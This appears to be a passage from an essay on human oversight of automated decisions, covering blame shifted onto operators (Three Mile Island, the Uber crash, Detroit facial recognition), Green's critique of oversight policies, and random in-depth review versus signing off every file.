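One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in one tank, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them. They shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and early news reports blamed human error. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suspected that Uber would not be at fault and raised the possibility of charging the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise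 the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

The operators in both cases did make mistakes, including the safety driver, who had been looking down, but Elish objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. The operator isn't always blamed. A radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and by the time the press reported it, months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

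Only seven of the 41 government policies Green surveyed asked for oversight to be meaningful, and none of the seven defined the term. The Spanish and Dutch guidance has since partly defined it. Green's larger complaint is that a promise of human oversight helps an agency adopt a bad algorithm, then lets its leaders blame front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

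Green would require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm and its proposed oversight both work, and then get public approval, before adopting the algorithm. Agencies would have to check whether overseers catch errors, but a single test at the start won't reveal ratio creep. If reviewers catch 95 percent of errors at 50 files a day, the agency needs to test them again before giving them 200 a day.

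Much of Green's evidence comes from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can look up the right answer. The argument is weaker for a pharmacist, who can compare the tablets with the prescription. Green also mentions one evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Critics of human oversight must also consider that even a weak overseer may deter misconduct, handle unusual cases, and be accountable for the result. GMAC's signer described his methods under oath, and a former Cigna doctor described batch denials to reporters. A fully automated process might have had no such witness. But both spoke after the harm was done, and the risk of exposure had not stopped either company. The Allegheny staff are better evidence that people can handle exceptions, though they needed enough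 time and freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people responsible, since society can't hold a machine to account in the same way. But that doesn't settle whether to blame the person who signed or the manager who set the pace.

Some of these benefits don't require a person to look at everything. A reviewer who spends 36 seconds on each of 100 files could instead spend an hour on one chosen at random. The longer check is more likely to uncover a faulty record or deliberate fraud, and because any file might be chosen, the people who prepare them have a reason to be careful with all of them. But the other 99 files would go unchecked, so an unusual case that someone might have noticed in 36 seconds would get through. A law that requires a signature on every file rules out this approach, even where the longer checks would prevent more harm.
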